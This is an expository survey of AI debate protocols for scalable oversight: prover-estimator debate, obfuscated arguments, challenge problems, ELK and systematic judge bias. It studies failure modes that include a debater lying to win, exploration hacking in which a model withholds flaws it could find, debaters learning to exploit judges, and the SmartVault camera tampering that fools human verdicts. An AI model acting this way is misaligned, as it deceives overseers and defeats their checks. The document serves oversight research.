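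Independence is also hard to establish. Brown-Cohen and Irving leave open whether a judge who sees three pieces of evidence could accurately say whether their truth-values are independent. The protocol cannot resolve this, because checking single pieces shows how often each is wrong but not whether they are wrong together. The forum note *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction* considers the extreme case, in which all the evidence depends on one hidden assumption. If that assumption fails 5% of the time, a vote fails 5% of the time whether it covers 21 pieces or a million. Even if the errors in any two pieces have a correlation of only 0.01, an average over any number of pieces is no steadier than one over 100 independent pieces.

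Independence therefore matters for safety as well as usefulness. The soundness half of Theorem 6.1 does not need stability, but it assumes that the rule for combining subclaims is correct. Suppose Alice says that a drug works because most of 21 studies found a benefit, but all 21 used the same faulty blood test. The judge may correctly confirm that each study found a benefit, even though the drug does nothing. Even if Bob knows the test is faulty, he gains nothing by being honest. If he gives the drug a 10% chance of working and accepts all 21 findings, his credences are inconsistent under the rule, which lets Alice collect the difference.

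Alice could be required to add another subclaim, that the studies share no serious flaw. Under the corrected definition, one more essential subclaim is acceptable because it raises ρ only from about 1.9 to 2.9. But arguing for this subclaim means ruling out every serious flaw the studies might share, and that argument may be as fragile as an argument that a number has no factor in a long range.

### The 2025 exchange over completeness

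The disagreement over what the protocol had achieved became public in the comments on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post in June and July 2025. The technical work impressed Barnes, but she did not think it should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods that divide questions recursively. She found the words "avoiding obfuscation" in the paper's title a bit misleading.

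Jacob Pfau, who has written with Irving on related problems, asked why and suggested two possible reasons. Barnes might already have known that obfuscation threatens only completeness, though Pfau thought the result should still significantly change the views of most people who knew about the problem. Or she might doubt that Bob's strategy, which is small in theory, would take little enough computation to be practical.

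Barnes gave the first reason. She had always thought of obfuscation as a completeness problem and did not think the protocol solved the examples in the 2020 post.

In the physics examples in Barnes and Christiano's post, the two sides' answers on the leaves of the honest arguments differed by at most about four percentage points. With a gap this small, an honest prover could fail. If Bob gives a true leaf a probability of 96%, Alice can win at most 0.04 by betting that this is too low. If a lay judge wrongly rejects such leaves 5% of the time, Alice loses 0.01 on average, even though she is right and Bob is wrong. She would then learn from the rewards not to make the argument.

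Barnes acknowledged that these examples might be atypical. She thought it plausible that her 2020 recipe for obfuscating any claim fails under fairly weak assumptions about how the debaters' knowledge is organised. The honest players in her experiments might also have used poor tactics, and could have relied more on independent lines of evidence. For example, a debater arguing about the melting iceberg might offer a kitchen experiment and a computer simulation instead of a long derivation about forces.

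Irving agreed with Barnes's first comment and did not argue that the theorem had settled the matter. According to the post, the paper does not resolve whether most questions have stable arguments in practice. Irving wanted more experiments with people, and datasets built to expose obfuscation, because the experiments since 2020 had been too weak to detect it. Barnes favoured well-trained judges who study each debate closely. She wanted experimenters to test whether judges reach the right answer very reliably, not just whether debate beats a baseline by a statistically significant margin.

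Pfau took a more practical view of why completeness matters. Language models already transfer much of what they learn on checkable problems to looser ones, and Pfau thought debate's relevance depends on how much effort it takes to make this transfer more reliable. On that view, debate can be worth using even if it leaves out many true arguments. Pfau still considered it a priority to find out how often stable ones exist, and suggested a test. Two debaters see a textbook proof of theorem X, the judge does not, and they debate whether the proof uses theorem Y. The dishonest debater can describe a different proof that is also correct, so the honest one has to argue from what makes a proof natural or clear. Pfau could not say what would count as independent evidence in this test.

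Thomas Kwa asked for an example of a claim that might have no stable argument. Barnes answered that the stability requirement excludes any structure in which errors can accumulate, such as a proof that needs every step. She was using the 2025 definition, which she understood to require that the conclusion have a smaller error than the largest error among its subclaims. The corrected definition lets errors grow by a factor of ρ, so it allows such proofs, but they require more computation. Barnes also noted that a debater can trade stability against compactness, and that the argument should be judged by how quickly searching it yields evidence about who is lying.

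Irving replied that Alice must also know the answers to her own subclaims, since otherwise a mathematical trick would make almost anything stable. The trick is that a table of true-or-false answers can be extended to a polynomial with values at vastly more points. If the range of numbers is large enough, changing one entry in the table changes the polynomial at most points, so any error leaves plenty of evidence. But Alice may know every answer in the table and still be unable to compute the polynomial's other values.

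*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* suggests a more direct remedy for mathematical subclaims, which is for debaters to prove them in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and save debate for the fuzzier ones. This would work well if every fragile argument could be written formally, but some are hard to formalize. For example, a single exception would falsify the claim that a company's computer network has no exploitable weakness, but nobody has a formal description of the staff who hold the passwords.

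### A limit on what better rules can do

Li and colleagues published a paper in October 2026 that limits how much a cleverer protocol could help. They use the fact that the smallest ρ for which a split is stable equals its fractional block sensitivity, a quantity already known in complexity theory. Fractional block sensitivity measures how many random checks it takes to find an error big enough to change the conclusion.

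In their protocol, Alice states an answer to every subclaim, and Bob gives each subclaim a weight instead of a credence. He chooses the weights so that any set of errors that would overturn the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1, and he keeps the sum of all the weights, ρ, as small as possible. If ρ exceeds an agreed limit, Alice loses immediately. Otherwise Bob picks the next subclaim at random, in proportion to the weights. If Alice has lied, her wrong answers have a total weight of at least 1, so he picks one of them with probability at least 1/ρ. After *d* splits, he has caught her with probability at least 1/ρ<sup>*d*</sup>.

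Li and colleagues give the example of a claim that is true if most of 99 published papers support it. If Alice says that two-thirds do but the claim is false, at least a quarter of the papers she counts don't support it, and a few random checks will probably expose her. If she says that only 50 do, a single miscounted paper would make the claim false, so Bob has to check all 50.

The table applies the same calculation to arguments with three levels, where every split has the form described.

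| Support for each claim | ρ | Leaves | Average number of debates needed to catch a lie, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 20 subclaims must hold | 20 | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| Most of 21 must hold; Alice says 11 do | 11 | 9,261 | 1,331 |
| Most of 21 must hold; Alice says 14 do | 3.5 | 9,261 | 43 |
| Most of 21 must hold; Alice says all do | 1.9 | 9,261 | 7 |

This protocol covers the same arguments as prover-estimator debate and gives stronger guarantees. It works on every question, not just on average, and honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. This strengthens the case that debate can work without truthful reports when arguments are stable. It also shows that credences are not essential in such cases, because random checks are enough.

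Li and colleagues then prove that no protocol can do much better if it uses human judgement only by asking for verdicts. Suppose every split in an argument has a sensitivity of at least ρ, and each leaf poses a different question. A checker that reaches the right verdict with probability at least 1 − ε then needs at least (1 − 2ε) · ρ<sup>*d*</sup> human judgements. For an argument halved ten times, in which every step must hold, 99% reliability takes at least 1,004 of the 1,024 possible judgements. For arguments of this form, the theorem makes precise the limit that Barnes and Christiano described in 2020.

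*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) takes a different approach but has a similar restriction. It replaces the two debaters with a single prover, who uses cryptography to commit to a full list of questions and answers before the verifier checks a random sample of them. The number of checks grows as 1/ε, where ε describes how robust the computation is to wrong answers in the list. If one wrong answer in a million can change the result, the verifier needs about a million checks.

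None of these works measures how common stable arguments are. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, expects that most computations in practice will have at least one unstable point. For example, a debater may restate a vague question before presenting evidence, and a mistake in the restatement would ruin everything after it. One such point per split is tolerable under the corrected definition, but the effect accumulates across levels. With five levels of votes on 21 pieces of evidence, one essential subclaim at each level raises ρ<sup>*d*</sup> from about 25 to about 208. AISI has asked researchers to build a dataset of debate questions to probe the obfuscation problem.

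The lower bound holds even if Bob is honest and sees the whole argument, but it assumes he can learn whether a leaf is true only by asking for a human judgement. A real debater might recognise a false step on sight, a case the bound does not cover. Li and colleagues leave open whether a protocol could use Bob's ability to solve the same problems as Alice.

The original argument for a reduction to ELK was about Bob's ability to find flaws. Neither the bets nor a small number of random checks can show whether he would have found a flaw in a fragile argument. So for such arguments, credences do not remove the need for a truthful report from him, and a protocol without one has to reveal his ability in some other way.

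## Testing a debater's claim that it would have found a flaw

One way to learn whether a debater would have found a flaw is to test it on flaws that somebody else already knows about. In her June 2025 comments on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Barnes described two hopes. The first was that obfuscated arguments would rarely arise in practice, and the second was that a protocol could recognise arguments in which the debaters would easily see which branch contained a flaw. Testing debaters on known flaws could help achieve the second.

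On her account, this is the main difference, apart from length, between a proof that RSA-2048 is composite and an argument that it has no factors. The proof relies on lemmas about a primality test, and debaters who have learned enough mathematics can quickly tell whether a proposed lemma is correct. For example, a dishonest debater might propose that *n* must be prime if dividing 2<sup>*n*−1</sup> by *n* leaves a remainder of 1. A well-trained opponent would know that 341 passes this test but equals 11 × 31. No comparable knowledge helps anyone tell which range of numbers contains a factor of RSA-2048.

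### Ability and belief

A debater who says "I would have found a flaw" is predicting its own performance, and a judge can check such predictions without learning what the debater believes. An editor can test how well a proofreader catches spelling mistakes by planting some in a page and counting how many the proofreader marks. Similarly, a debater's record on planted flaws gives an estimate of *q*, the chance that it would have found a flaw if there were one. If the debater finds the flaw in all of 300 test arguments, the judge can be 95% confident that *q* is at least 99%. The judge could then put a good deal of trust in a long argument in which the debater finds no flaw.

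Testing the debater on planted flaws could give better evidence than a sincere report, because a debater can be honestly mistaken about its own abilities. But the test works only if the planted flaws are as hard to find as a flaw in the real argument. Flaws in arguments that people can already check are likely to be too easy to find. So the tester needs to know the answers to some problems that are as hard as the real one.

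### Challenge problems

Brown-Cohen and Irving's *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) proposes a way for one debater to make such problems for the other. In its model of debate, the debaters either know that the answer to a question is yes, know that it is no, or don't know. One debater, Alice, obfuscates by answering yes or no when she doesn't know. Barnes and Christiano's team had similarly described the equivalent problem for amplification as splitting a question into parts that the model doesn't know how to answer.

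Suppose Alice's argument has 1,000 steps, and explaining each one to a person would take another 1,000. Writing everything out takes a million steps. If Bob can point to a false step, Alice has to expand only that one, and the debate takes about 2,000 steps. If he cannot, he has to check the full million. The 2024 proposal lets him try to show that Alice does not know the answers, even if he cannot show which one is wrong.

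1. Alice writes out her argument, with an answer to every subquestion.
2. Bob either disputes one of her answers, as in ordinary debate, or makes up a similar question to which he secretly holds the answer.
3. If he makes up a question, he puts it to a fresh copy of Alice that has not seen the debate.
4. If the copy gives a definite answer, Bob may continue the debate on his own question.
5. If the copy says "I don't know", Bob has to dispute one of the answers in Alice's argument after all.

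In the factoring example, Alice divides the possible factors of a huge number into ranges and claims that every range is empty. Bob picks two primes, multiplies them and asks the copy about the product. With small numbers, he might choose 89 and 97 and ask whether their product, 8,633, has a factor between 80 and 92. If the copy says no, as Alice did about each of her ranges, Bob steers the debate to 89, and the judge confirms by division that it is a factor. If Alice could search such ranges, the copy would have said yes.

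A copy could pass one test by guessing, so Bob can repeat the test. If he chooses a range with a factor in it half of the time, a copy that cannot factor has only about a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting ten questions in a row right. Bob has to use a fresh copy because the original Alice would know that his question was a test.

The test examines Alice, whereas the case for a reduction to ELK concerned Bob's ability to find flaws in her argument. If both debaters are copies of one model, Bob can answer any question that Alice can. Irving made this assumption explicit in a 2025 reply to a reader of Brown-Cohen and Irving's later post, writing that any result of this sort needs a guarantee that Bob knows what Alice knows. He expected that to hold if the two are similar and Bob can see either Alice's thoughts or her context, but not if Alice is a stronger or very different model.

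### Problems with and without a secret answer

Challenge problems work in general only if Bob can make a question together with a secret that lets him answer it, where neither debater could answer it without the secret. Cryptographers call such a secret a trapdoor. The copy of Alice must also be unable to tell Bob's questions from those that come up in real debates.

Multiplying two primes gives Bob a trapdoor, but he has to choose the primes carefully. If they are too close together, their product is easy to factor, even when it is enormous. For example, 8,633 is 93<sup>2</sup> − 4<sup>2</sup>, so it equals (93 − 4) × (93 + 4). A copy of Alice could pass a test that used such numbers without being able to factor RSA-2048. If a number looks unusual, the copy might also recognise it as one of Bob's and truthfully say that it does not know the answer.

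For some problems, Bob cannot make a trapdoor. Brown-Cohen and Irving give an example based on a cryptographic hash function, for which nobody knows a better way to find an input with a given output than trial and error. The function *h* takes two strings, *x* and *w*, and produces a third. In the first version of the puzzle, the debaters receive *x* and have to find a *w* for which the output is a fixed target, such as all zeros. To make a challenge, Bob would need an *x* with a solution he already knew, and finding such a pair takes as much work as solving the puzzle. In the second version, the target *y* is part of the question, so Bob can pick *x* and *w* at random and set *y* to the output.

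| Problem | How Bob makes a challenge | His work |
|---|---|---|
| Does this number have a factor in this range? | He multiplies two secret primes | Finding two primes and one multiplication |
| Find *w* so that *h*(*x*, *w*) is all zeros | He tries values until one works | More than 10<sup>38</sup> tries, for an output of 128 bits |
| Find *w* so that *h*(*x*, *w*) = *y* | He picks *x* and *w*, then computes *y* | One use of the hash function |

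The first hash puzzle could support an obfuscated argument. If *w* can be ten bits longer than the target, there are about 1,000 solutions on average, so both debaters can be almost certain that at least one exists. Alice can still deny this, divide the possible values of *w* into small ranges, and claim that none contains a solution. Bob cannot find a solution or make a challenge that would expose her. This case is artificial, but Brown-Cohen and Irving asked for problems that break down naturally into hard parts without trapdoors.

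They suggest that Bob succeeds in the second version because he is free to choose the output. The same freedom helps with some other hard problems. One is finding true-or-false values for many variables that satisfy a long list of conditions, such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". Bob can choose the values first and then write conditions that they satisfy.

It is harder for Bob to make his puzzles look like real ones. If he writes random three-part conditions and discards those that his secret values don't satisfy, each variable appears in the form that matches its secret value four times out of seven, rather than half the time. With enough conditions, a copy of Alice could notice the imbalance and use it to work out the secret. Brown-Cohen and Irving found no general way to choose *x* and *w* so that the resulting questions would look like real ones.

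They also considered restricting debate to a class of problems in which Bob could always make a challenge. Suppose that whenever debaters might have to find something that passes a test, they are about as likely to have to find something that fails it. Bob can then test any candidate and ask for something with the same result, because he already has the candidate as an answer.

The restriction fails because reversing a question can make it far harder. A computer can easily check whether a road map contains a route of at most 100 kilometres between two towns. The reverse question is whether the map contains a route of more than 100 kilometres between them that never visits a town twice, and nobody knows a fast method that works on every map. A class of problems that satisfied the restriction would include the second question about as often as the first. Even if an honest Alice knew everything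 about short routes, she would then face questions that no debater with ordinary computing power could be expected to answer.

### Answering "I don't know"

A reader of the 2024 post asked why the copy of Alice could not just say "I don't know". Under the rules, Bob would then have to return to her argument and choose a branch blindly. A judge could discourage this response by mixing Bob's questions with questions from Alice's own argument and putting them all to fresh copies. Copies that could not tell the two kinds apart would either claim to know the answers to both, and risk exposure on Bob's questions, or admit ignorance of both, which would contradict Alice.

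The reader was thinking of a harder case, where Alice knows the secret factors of the original number. A copy of her would notice that it did not know the factors of Bob's number and could behave differently. Its refusal to answer would then show little about the original argument. An honest expert might also have good reason to refuse, since someone who has studied one rare disease for years may know nothing about a similar one.

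Brown-Cohen and Irving accepted the difficulty in their reply. Repeated answers of "I don't know" count against Alice only if there is reason to think the two problems are about equally hard for her. They did not know how to formalise that kind of similarity usefully, so they could not make the protocol work. In factoring, a judge can at least require Bob to generate his numbers the same way the original was generated. It is much less clear what would make two questions about icebergs, or about two companies' business plans, equally difficult for a particular model.

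The same discussion contains an idea for a test that needs no secret answers. When the task is to find the best of something, Alice often gives her best answer so far and knows that more work might improve it. The judge can let Bob use more computing power than Alice, then let Alice use more than Bob, and see whether the verdict changes. The test fails on factoring because there is a huge gap between finding nothing and finding a factor, so somewhat more computing power usually achieves nothing. The proposal would therefore need a proof that such gaps occur only in problems with some further structure that a protocol can exploit. Factoring has such structure, since Bob can build a problem from its answer. The hash puzzle with a fixed target has the same kind of gap, but Bob can't build it from its answer, so a proof would have to exclude problems like it or show that they have some other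 structure a protocol can exploit.

Another suggestion was to look for the circumstances in which obfuscation is possible. Spreading the chance of error thinly over many leaves is easy in an argument about a number's factors, but it may be recognisably difficult on other subjects. One commenter proposed trying to build an obfuscated argument about a primality test, to see what obstacles arose. If such obstacles are common, a judge could sometimes trust an argument because of its subject, without testing either debater.

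### Consequences for the reduction to ELK

If challenge problems worked for most questions, debate would not need a solution to ELK for those questions. The judge could tell obfuscated arguments from sound ones, because Alice could pass the test only if she could answer the kind of question her argument depends on. The judge could then accept some of the fragile arguments that prover-estimator debate rejects as unstable, without relying on either debater's reports about its beliefs. ELK would still be unsolved for anything a model knows but cannot argue for.

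A good test record would show only how well Bob does on average. A debater that finds 99% of planted flaws might miss the one that matters, especially if Alice looks for flaws that debaters like Bob tend to overlook. Bob might also see a flaw and not point it out. AISI's *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning* describes this as a possible result of exploration hacking, in which a model withholds its best answers during training so that training doesn't change its behaviour. If Bob did well on the tests but held back in real debates, his record would give the judge false confidence in Alice's arguments.

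### Later work

The reply about "I don't know" also mentioned that a different protocol with better properties was coming soon. This was presumably prover-estimator debate, which does not use challenge problems. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* assumes something close to scrutability, since its guarantee for honest provers covers only arguments in which the prover can answer every subquestion. But the protocol does not test whether the prover can do this, so an honest Alice might be able to answer every subquestion in a fragile argument and still have no way to prove that she can.

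AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory* lists open problems and cites the 2024 proposal as earlier research. One of the problems is to bring counterarguments and cross-examination back into debate while still avoiding obfuscation. Questioning a fresh copy of Alice is a form of cross-examination, so a workable challenge protocol would be one way to do this.

Li and colleagues returned to the underlying idea in October 2026. They suggested that a protocol might get past the limit they had proved if Bob could exploit Alice's limited computing power, but they did not propose a way to do this. Their proof allows Alice to follow any strategy, even one that needs more computing power than any real model has, so it does not rule out a protocol that works only because her computing power is limited, as the challenge does in the factoring example.

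## Whether credences track the truth or only human judgement

In prover-estimator debate, the judge never has to ask what Bob believes, but his credences could still describe either the truth or only human judgement. Only the last round compares them with anything outside the debate, which is a human verdict on a leaf claim. Training therefore rewards Bob for predicting that verdict. If a person would wrongly call the claim true, Bob loses by giving it a low credence, however good his reasons.

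*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* defines correct answers in the same way for its theorem. The correct answer to a leaf is the answer that human judgement gives, and the correct answer to any larger claim follows from the correct answers to its parts. A prover who answers correctly in this sense gives the answer that people would reach if they checked every step of a complete argument. When Alice cannot distinguish Bob's credences from the truth, "the truth" therefore means the results of that check.

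This resembles human simulation, the ELK failure in which a reporter says what a person would believe. But a human simulator asked how many primes lie below 2<sup>40</sup> would give a person's guess, whereas Bob has to estimate the total that a trillion human checks would produce. People can test single numbers reliably, so that total is the true count. Bob's credences in large claims can therefore be much more accurate than anyone's opinion of those claims, but their accuracy still depends on the accuracy of the leaf verdicts.

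### A tampered camera

Suppose SmartVault carries out one of the camera-tampering plans that worried Christiano and colleagues. The diamond disappears in the morning, but every camera still shows it, and Alice and Bob both know this. The debate is over whether the diamond was in the room that afternoon.

Alice says it was, and offers three leaves: the diamond was on its pedestal at one o'clock, at two and at three. Her claim counts as true if at least two of them are true. The judge decides each leaf by looking at the footage for that hour. All three leaves are false, but the judge will call them all true.

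With one split and ρ = 2, the stakes for the three stages are again 1/4, 1/2 and 1. Alice bets that Bob's credences are too low.

| Bob's credence in the main claim | Bob's credence in each leaf | Opening | First round | Leaf | Alice's average total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/8 | 0 | 1/2 | 0.625 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

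The rewards push both debaters towards the false answer. Bob loses whatever Alice wins, so he does worst in the first row, where his credences are all accurate, and best in the last row, where he is certain of four false claims. If Alice instead says truthfully that the diamond is gone, and supports this with the same three leaves, she earns nothing when Bob has the credences in the last row.

Alice's argument is short and stable, and the judge could examine every leaf, so even a complete solution to the obfuscated arguments problem would not help. An honest Alice might do better with other evidence, such as a maintenance log showing that a robot arm had moved a screen in front of the camera. If the judge can understand the log and the system has not altered it, human judgement is sound on at least one leaf. The case is hopeless only if all the evidence the judge can assess is misleading,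 a possibility ELK is also meant to cover.

### Where people judge leaves well

The usual defence of debate is that it should end at questions people can answer. AISI describes scalable oversight, the family of methods that includes debate, as reducing hard problems to easier ones "where human judgment can be relied upon". If human judgement is reliable on those easier questions, a model should give the same credence whether it is predicting the verdict or reporting the truth. Ending at such questions also makes the credences trainable, because developers can check a predicted verdict by asking a person for the actual one. They have no similar way to check a report of what a model believes about a hidden diamond.

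The verdicts don't have to be perfect. If judges make random errors on 2% of leaves, Bob does best by giving true leaves a credence of 98% and false ones 2%, which still separates them clearly. Developers could also ask five people about each leaf and take the majority answer. If their errors are independent, the majority will be wrong less than once in 10,000 leaves. But if all five watch the same faked footage, they will all make the same mistake, and the majority answer will be wrong too.

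Evidence about how well people judge such questions is mixed. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat et al., 2026) reanalysed earlier work in which simple oversight methods appeared to succeed, and concluded that the evaluators probably succeeded partly because they knew things the models didn't. This advantage shrinks as models improve, so judges who do well with today's models may be less reliable with later ones.

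A debate can also change how carefully a judge checks. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports experiments with code and logic problems whose answers a program could verify. One model proposed an answer, another criticised it, and a weaker model judged. Debate did better than consultancy, in which the judge hears from a single adviser, in three of five model pairings. It helped when the critic could tell right answers from wrong ones better than the judge could, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of summarising them.

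In the other two pairings, debate had no effect, and the judges' rate of checking fell by tens of percentage points once a critic took part. A judge who stops checking has to trust the debater, so truthful reports are needed again. Human judges may behave differently, but the result suggests that developers should measure the quality of leaf verdicts inside debates, where a debater is trying to influence the judge.

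### Systematic human error

Charlie Steiner raised the problem of biased judges in the comments on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post. Suppose people always find negative-sounding claims improbable and positive-sounding ones probable. Alice writes the subclaims and chooses which one to pursue, so she can exploit the bias. Bob might defend himself by predicting what the human will say. Steiner thought this would fail, because human judgements need not be consistent with each other.

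For example, suppose the main claim is that an operation is reasonably safe. Alice can end the debate by asking either whether it is reasonably safe if 90 in 100 patients survive or whether it is reasonably safe if 10 in 100 die. The facts are identical, but 80% of judges say yes to the first question and only 30% to the second. Alice sees Bob's credence in the main claim before she chooses the wording, so she can bet "too high" and use the second wording if he says 80%, or bet "too low" and use the first if he says 30%. His safest credence is 55%, and she still gains 0.25 on average, before the multiplier for that round.

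Alice can make this profit whether or not the operation is safe. The soundness theorem does not rule this out, because it assumes that the answers to subclaims are consistent with one another, so that each claim has one correct answer however Alice argues about it. Biased judges can violate that assumption even if no leaf is hard to understand.

Irving replied that debate is a way to speed up a very large evaluation, which people could in principle do themselves by following every branch of the argument. The safety of debate then depends on whether every slightly altered version of that full evaluation would be safe, and whether training for debate produces one of those versions. He said that systematic human bias can make the first condition fail, regardless of the second.

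Obfuscation is a problem because the judge's time is limited. A judge with unlimited time would read every leaf of the argument and find the false one. More time would not help with the tampered camera, because a million people checking every frame would approve the plan just as one person would. Prover-estimator debate addresses only the problem of limited time. Someone could therefore accept that it solves obfuscation and still hold that debate needs help from ELK, because human judgements about individual leaves can be wrong.

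Irving called human bias a big issue. He was particularly concerned about organisations that plan to use scalable oversight on automated safety research, since people like to be optimistic that new safety schemes will work. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues developed this concern in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (May 2026), arguing that alignment research contains many tasks with no clear standard of success, on which human judgement is systematically flawed. AI systems could then produce convincing but badly misleading safety assessments without intending to sabotage the work.

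Optimisation makes this worse. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) explains that training removes the mistakes reviewers catch, so those that remain tend to be the ones reviewers are least likely to notice. Results from training debaters are mixed. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) cites work by Wells and colleagues in which training against a weaker AI judge raised accuracy in mathematics, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) found that debate could keep an AI judge robust throughout training.

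### Letting Bob overrule some verdicts

Irving (2025) proposed a partial remedy in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a month before the prover-estimator post. He assumes that people answer at most a small fraction ε of questions wrongly, but nobody knows which ones. Before the debate, Bob chooses a rule for rejecting human answers, which may cover at most a fraction ε of questions. Whenever the debate reaches a question the rule covers, he may replace the human's answer with any answer he likes.

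If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win only with an argument that would survive errors in any fraction ε of the answers. Suppose there are 1,000 equally common questions and ε is 1%, so Bob can overrule ten answers. If Alice's claim needs support from a majority of the answers and 600 support it, she still has 590 after Bob overrules ten. But if her claim needs all 1,000, Bob can defeat it by overruling one. Irving was unsure what would happen if the debaters had limited computing power.

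Bob rejects whichever answers it helps him most to reject, whether or not he believes they are wrong, and Alice's argument has to succeed despite those rejections. The remedy therefore does not rely on truthful reports, but, like the stability condition, it excludes many true arguments.

The measured value of ε also depends on whether developers count the questions people normally receive or those that trained debaters bring to the judge. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* warns that debaters might concentrate on strange questions that make up a tiny part of ordinary experience. People could then be right 99% of the time in general but wrong in most debates.

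In the SmartVault example, the outcome depends on which questions Bob's 1% allowance applies to. Suppose questions about vault footage make up one in a million of the questions people normally answer, but nearly all the questions these debaters ask. If the allowance applies to ordinary questions, Bob can overrule every verdict on the footage. He can then defeat the false claim that the diamond is safe, but he could defeat a true one just as easily. If the allowance applies to the debaters' questions, he can overrule only about one verdict in a hundred, and the false claim wins.

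Wei Dai made a similar objection in the comments. Dai replaced the human judge with an oracle that correctly answers whether any given computer program will eventually stop, and considered a debate about one particular program. The answers relevant to that program are a tiny fraction of all the answers the oracle could give, so Bob can reject them all. Alice then wins only if she can prove her claim without the oracle.

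Dai also asked how anyone could measure ε by experiment when many of the questions have no known right answer. Irving gave two partial replies. The first was that more time and expertise sometimes produce better answers, which developers could compare with ordinary verdicts if they know which distribution of questions to sample. The second was that developers could raise ε until debate stops making progress on the task they care about, then lower it slightly. He admitted that the second "isn't amazing", since it bases ε on how high it can go before debate stops working rather than on how often people are wrong.

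A rule that covers every possible question is also far too large to write down in practice, so Irving suggests saving a copy of Bob, called Cliff, at the start of the debate. Whenever the debate reaches a human verdict, the protocol restores Cliff to his saved state and asks him whether to reject it, so he cannot adapt his answers to the course of the debate. Developers can also test him on sample questions to check that he does not reject too many. But Cliff may have to work out a great deal in advance, and Irving did not know how to avoid this.

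### Whether Bob knows what Alice knows

Even if the leaf verdicts are perfect, Bob can predict them well only if he knows roughly as much as Alice. A commenter called Gurkenglas asked Brown-Cohen and Irving what happens when Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob does not. In the earlier example with one false subclaim among four, Alice wins 0.75 from Bob if she knows which subclaim is false and he does not. With one split and ρ = 2, an honest prover with a stable argument can be sure of only 0.25, a third of what Alice wins by lying.

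Irving answered that the two debaters have the same heuristics, which the paper represents as a set of functions that both can call. In practice, the debaters would be the same language model or similar ones. Gurkenglas replied that the paper never mentioned an assumption that Alice cannot hide a flaw from Bob. Irving accepted that the team, which had worked with this assumption for years, had failed to state it explicitly. His condition is that Bob be similar to Alice and able to see her thoughts or her context. This matters because a stronger or very different Alice could find arguments that she can navigate but Bob cannot defend against.

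In the soundness theorem, Bob gets this knowledge by querying Alice's strategy. A trained estimator is a separate network, so developers have to give it comparable knowledge another way. Whether this reintroduces part of the ELK problem depends on what Alice knows and how similar Alice and the estimator are.

The easiest case is knowledge in Alice's context, meaning the text she has been given. If she made a large number by multiplying two primes and her notes contain the primes, a copy of her that reads the same notes will know them too. Developers could also copy her internal state into a model with the same weights, which doesn't require a person to interpret that state or Alice to report anything truthfully.

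If Alice worked out the location of the flaw after reading her notes, Bob can repeat the work or read her written reasoning, but that reasoning might leave out the important step. Bob would then be in much the same position as a person in the ELK problem, relying on an account he cannot fully check. If he is a copy of Alice, he has an advantage over that person because he can start from the same notes and try to reach the same conclusion.

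The similarity to ELK is closest when Alice is a different model and Bob has to learn from her internal calculations. Something must then translate her representation of the problem into one Bob can use, much as a reporter must translate the SmartVault predictor's representation. Evidence that Bob uses her calculations would not show that he understands them. The Alignment Research Center found this difficulty in a proposal to reward reporters whose answers respond to changes in the predictor's state. A reporter could use that state as a source of random numbers to pick a scene consistent with the footage, then answer questions about that scene. Its answers would change with the predictor's state without revealing what the predictor knew.

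Unlike the SmartVault reporter, Bob loses if he misreads Alice's calculations and she bets on what she knows, so training can correct him. He also needs only the knowledge that would help her bet, and he never has to explain it to a person. His task is therefore narrower than ELK, though it may still be hard when Alice is much stronger. Training cannot correct Bob if Alice does not use her knowledge during training, or in the tampered-camera case, where neither debater can gain from knowing that the diamond is gone.

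If Bob is a copy of Alice, he is well placed to notice what she is hiding, but he is also likely to share her mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues list shared weights, data and training methods among the reasons errors may be more correlated in AI research than in human research. If both debaters wrongly believe a subclaim is true, neither has a reason to challenge it, so the judge may never see it.

Young (2026), in *Knowledge Divergence and the Value of Debate for Scalable Oversight*, goes further and argues that debate between models with the same knowledge has no advantage over training a single model with AI feedback. Young represents each model's knowledge as a set of directions in a geometric space, and the quality of an answer as its extent along one preferred direction. If the better-informed model can score *K* alone, and the other model's separate knowledge is worth *η*, the gain from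 debate is

√(*K*<sup>2</sup> + *η*<sup>2</sup>) − *K*.

With *K* = 0.6, the gain is zero when *η* is zero, about 0.008 when *η* is 0.1, and about 0.25 when *η* is 0.6. On this account, the similarity Irving requires removes the benefit of debate.

The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because Young assumes a judge who evaluates every answer perfectly. Such a judge needs debate only to combine what the debaters know. A human judge who cannot evaluate the answer can benefit even when the debaters know the same things. In the debate about counting primes, for example, Bob's choice of branch leads the judge to a number the judge can test.

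Young also presents debate between differently trained models as a form of ELK, in which the second model replaces a tool for reading the first model's internal state. In one constructed example, each model can score about 0.71 alone, but together they can score 1. Each must reveal what it knows or lose to the other's argument. Young proves that debate can fail to elicit this knowledge when a good answer needs contributions from both models, because a large enough bonus for competitive play leads them to withhold it. An imperfect judge may also fail to recognise the better answer when only one debater knows it.

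## Whether training produces the credences the protocol needs

Even if the judge's verdicts are reliable and Bob knows everything Alice knows, prover-estimator debate works only if training turns Bob into an estimator whose credences Alice cannot exploit. The theorems do not show that ordinary training will produce such an estimator, and a first attempt to train one failed. Larger experiments in 2026 had more success with simpler kinds of debate, in which the debaters do not state credences.

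### The estimator in the proof

The proof of the soundness theorem builds Bob's strategy by gradient descent, the general method that developers use to train neural networks, but they could not train Bob this way. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* states that the procedure "cannot be run". Each step needs the true answers to the subclaims, and finding those takes an exponential amount of computation.

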